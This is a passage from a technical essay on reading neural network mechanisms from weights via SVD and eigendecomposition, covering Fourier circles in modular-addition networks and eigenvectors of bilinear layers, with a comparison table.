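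Because the two singular values are nearly equal, the SVD determines the plane that contains the two waves but not a particular pair of directions within it. This does little harm here, because rotating a cosine within the plane only shifts its starting point, giving cos(wc − φ), and an analyst could still recognize the frequency.

Mixing between frequencies is a bigger problem. The coefficients for frequencies 14, 35 and 41 all lie between 41.8 and 44.8. If the singular values for 14 and 35 are also this close, one singular vector might be an equal blend of cos(w₁₄c) and cos(w₃₅c). Plotted against c, it would be an irregular curve, and the analyst would not see the circle for either frequency.

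Published weights from a replication show this in the embedding. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* describes a transformer with the same basic design that learned four frequencies. Its embedding has eight large singular values, which fall gradually from 6.19 to 4.63 with no gap larger than 0.37. The circles for the four frequencies should give four pairs of singular values, but the values alone do not show where one pair ends and the next begins. The fifth and sixth values should form a pair but differ by 0.33, while the sixth and seventh, which should belong to different pairs, differ by only 0.12.

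Frequencies 21 and 44 each account for about 27% of the embedding's variance. A plot of the embedding along its top two principal components shows a shapeless cloud that looks the same before training and after the model reaches perfect accuracy. When 575-lab projected the embedding onto the plane of one frequency at a time, a circle appeared in each of the four planes. Between 97.6% and 99.6% of the signal in each plane was at that plane's frequency, compared with a baseline of about 50%.

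In other networks, the singular directions do separate the frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in a network that adds modulo 91, the first two principal components form one circle and the third and fourth form another. Plotting the first component against the third gave no circle, because those two components have different frequencies. But in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), Ding, Guo and colleagues found that pairs of principal components only loosely approximated the circles in their networks, and used Fourier analysis instead.

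### Success in one matrix and failure in the next

The two outcomes can occur within one network. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, to add modulo 113. The network learned six frequencies, and the 12 important singular vectors of its unembedding form six consecutive pairs, each dominated by one frequency.

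Rangamani then projected the network's final hidden state onto these vectors. Combinations of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) fitted the projections with errors below 2%, so the singular vectors of this matrix do correspond to steps in the algorithm.

The embedding also has 12 important singular vectors, but its strongest term is approximately

0.65 sin(w₄₇n) + 0.4 cos(w₄₇n) + 0.5 cos(w₂₉n),

where n is the input number. About 30% of the squared weight in this expression belongs to a second frequency. Rangamani found no clear match between singular vectors and frequencies in the embedding or the two recurrent matrices. Removing the terms linked to one frequency from these matrices also weakened others. The frequencies may be further apart in strength in the unembedding, but Rangamani does not test that explanation. In other training runs, the unembedding's vectors were sometimes harder to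 interpret too.

When Rangamani removed one frequency at a time from the unembedding, accuracy never fell below 99.4%, because the remaining frequencies were enough. Removing three lowered accuracy to 87.3%, removing four to 28.3%, and removing all six to chance.

### Where the Fourier basis came from

Nanda and colleagues report that their co-author Tom Lieberum found, early in the research, that activations inside the transformer rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. In an account of the work, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda gives this as the reason for using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) describes how to see the pattern by running all 12,769 input pairs through the model and arranging each neuron's activations in a 113 × 113 grid, with rows and columns in numerical order.

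That ordering comes from the analyst. The model receives each number as a separate token, and nothing in its input shows that 6 comes after 5. If someone gave the tokens random names, the weights would have the same singular values and the same singular directions in the residual stream. But an analyst who listed the tokens alphabetically by those names would see noise instead of waves.

The task also explains why single frequencies are the right units. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives the Fourier basis from the operation of shifting every number by the same amount. A shift turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency, so it maps each frequency's plane onto itself. If two frequencies are blended, the shift turns the two parts by different angles, and the blend changes form. This argument does not depend on the singular values, so it can separate circles of exactly equal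 strength.

Other tasks need other bases. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, calls Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". Even for modular addition, the task does not determine which frequencies a network uses. 575-lab trained its model twice with the same settings, random seed and data, and got five frequencies in one run and four in the other. It attributes the difference to tiny variations in how the hardware rounded numbers.

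The network's neurons also separate the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that a simple formula with one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. The 44 neurons for frequency 14 affect the scores almost entirely through that frequency's sine and cosine. An analyst could therefore group the neurons by frequency to separate the circles. This grouping also shows where the multiplication in step 2 takes place. No SVD of the weights could show this, because multiplication is not linear.

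### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP layer without the nonlinear function, so each neuron computes (w·x)(z·x), where w and z are its two read directions. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, used these layers to make the nonlinear part of a network readable from its weights. In their language models, bilinear layers matched the loss of ordinary ones for the same training time but did slightly worse for the same amount of data.

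The layer's output is a sum of products of two input coordinates. Its weights therefore form a third-order tensor, a three-way table with one entry for each output coordinate and each pair of input coordinates. If we choose an output direction u, the table reduces to a single matrix Q, and the amount that the layer writes along u is xᵀQx. The products xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are equal, so we can average each entry of Q with its mirror image without changing the result. This makes Q symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors e and real eigenvalues λ, and

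xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Take a neuron that multiplies two inputs, so that it responds only when both are present. Its matrix and the resulting sum are

```
Q  =  |  0   0.5 |        x₁x₂  =  ¼(x₁ + x₂)²  -  ¼(x₁ - x₂)²
      | 0.5   0  |
```

The eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, and the eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the inputs. An SVD of Q would give both terms a strength of 0.5, so its singular vectors would be arbitrary. The eigendecomposition distinguishes the two terms because their eigenvalues have opposite signs. But each eigenvector mixes the two inputs, so an analyst has to read both eigenvectors together to see that the neuron detects a conjunction.

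### Recovering a hidden image

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer. The original challenge was to work out how a classifier had learned to label images of handwritten digits "true" or "false". The hidden rule was that an image is "true" if it closely resembles a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative.

They trained a bilinear network on the same task and took the difference between its two outputs as the direction u. One eigenvalue was 0.19, and the rest were at most 0.04 in size. The eigenvector e for the largest eigenvalue looked like the hidden picture. Because the layer squares (e·x), it responds equally to a strong match with the picture and a strong match with the picture's negative, as the rule requires.

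This is a clear success for reading a mechanism from weights, but the task suited the method unusually well because it has only one meaningful output direction and its rule is close to the square of a single dot product. The method does not work on the original classifier, which was not bilinear.

For ordinary digit recognition, Pearce and colleagues used each digit's output direction as u. The strongest eigenvectors for the digit 5 responded to its top stroke in different positions, and the next strongest responded to its lower part. Different training runs gave similar strongest eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

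When the training images had no added noise, the eigenvectors concentrated on a few outlying pixels. More noise made them look more like digits, while accuracy stayed between 97.2% and 98.1%. The researchers could use the eigenvectors to detect overfitting that was barely visible in these accuracy figures. To confirm that the patterns affect the model's behavior, the researchers turned them into masks and added the masks to images. The network misclassified these images much more often than images with scrambled versions of the same masks.

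### Choosing an output direction in a language model

A digit classifier has ten outputs with obvious meanings, but in the middle of a language model, the analyst first has to find meaningful output directions. Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, so this version of the method needs data.

In a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories, one feature responds to words such as "not" and raises the scores of positive words such as "good". Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, much as in the two-input example. A word's sentiment alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their effects cancel. When a negation is also present, the term with the positive eigenvalue outweighs the other. Together, the two terms have a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. The researchers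 say they cherry-picked this example.

They also ran a broader test on this model and two larger ones, with 12 and 16 layers. On inputs where a feature was active, its strongest eigenvector predicted its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained. The results improved greatly when the sparse autoencoders had trained for longer, so the correlations partly reflect the quality of the chosen directions.

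Superposition in the outputs makes this choice ambiguous. Suppose a layer writes (x₁)² along the output direction a₁, and (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)² along a₂. If an autoencoder returns a direction that reads both outputs equally, the matrix for that direction is proportional to

```
| 1.36  0.48 |
| 0.48  0.64 |
```

The matrix's eigenvectors are (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89), and neither matches a direction the layer uses. If the two output directions overlap, the matrix still mixes the two squares even when a₁ is chosen exactly, because the output measured along a₁ is the first square plus c times the second, where c is the cosine between the output directions.

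A direction perpendicular to a₂ would remove this interference, but the analyst would need to know a₂ already to choose it. When there are more output features than dimensions, no set of linear measurements can separate all of them. Pearce and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't require choosing outputs. It flattens the three-way table into a matrix and takes the SVD, but the SVD requires the output directions to be perpendicular, so it cannot return overlapping features.

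The eigenvectors for any one output must also be perpendicular to each other. Pearce and colleagues say an eigenvector isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning, and they expect this constraint to cause more trouble when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the three-way table instead.

### How the cases compare

The table also includes Franco and colleagues' toy attention network. Several conditions differ between networks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one. But it shows that perpendicular features and even inputs are not enough when strengths are close, and that a spectral method can work on uneven inputs if one term dominates.

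| Network | Linear map? | Distinct strengths? | Orthogonal features? | Evenly spread inputs? | What the spectral reading recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network of Saxe and colleagues | Yes | Depends on the data | Yes, for the modes | Yes, by assumption | Every mode with a distinct strength |
| Toy attention head of Franco and colleagues | Not after the softmax | Yes | Yes, after training | Roughly | All 40 features in the 20 chosen pairs |
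| Modular-addition transformer of 575-lab, embedding | No | No | Yes | Yes | The space shared by four circles, but not the separate circles |
| Recurrent network of Rangamani, unembedding | No | Possibly between frequencies | Yes | Not reported | One frequency for each pair of vectors |
| Bilinear classifier of Pearce and colleagues, hidden image | No, quadratic | Yes | Only one main feature | No | The hidden image |
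| Bilinear language models of Pearce and colleagues | No, quadratic within a layer | Varies | No | No | Approximate activations of features chosen beforehand |
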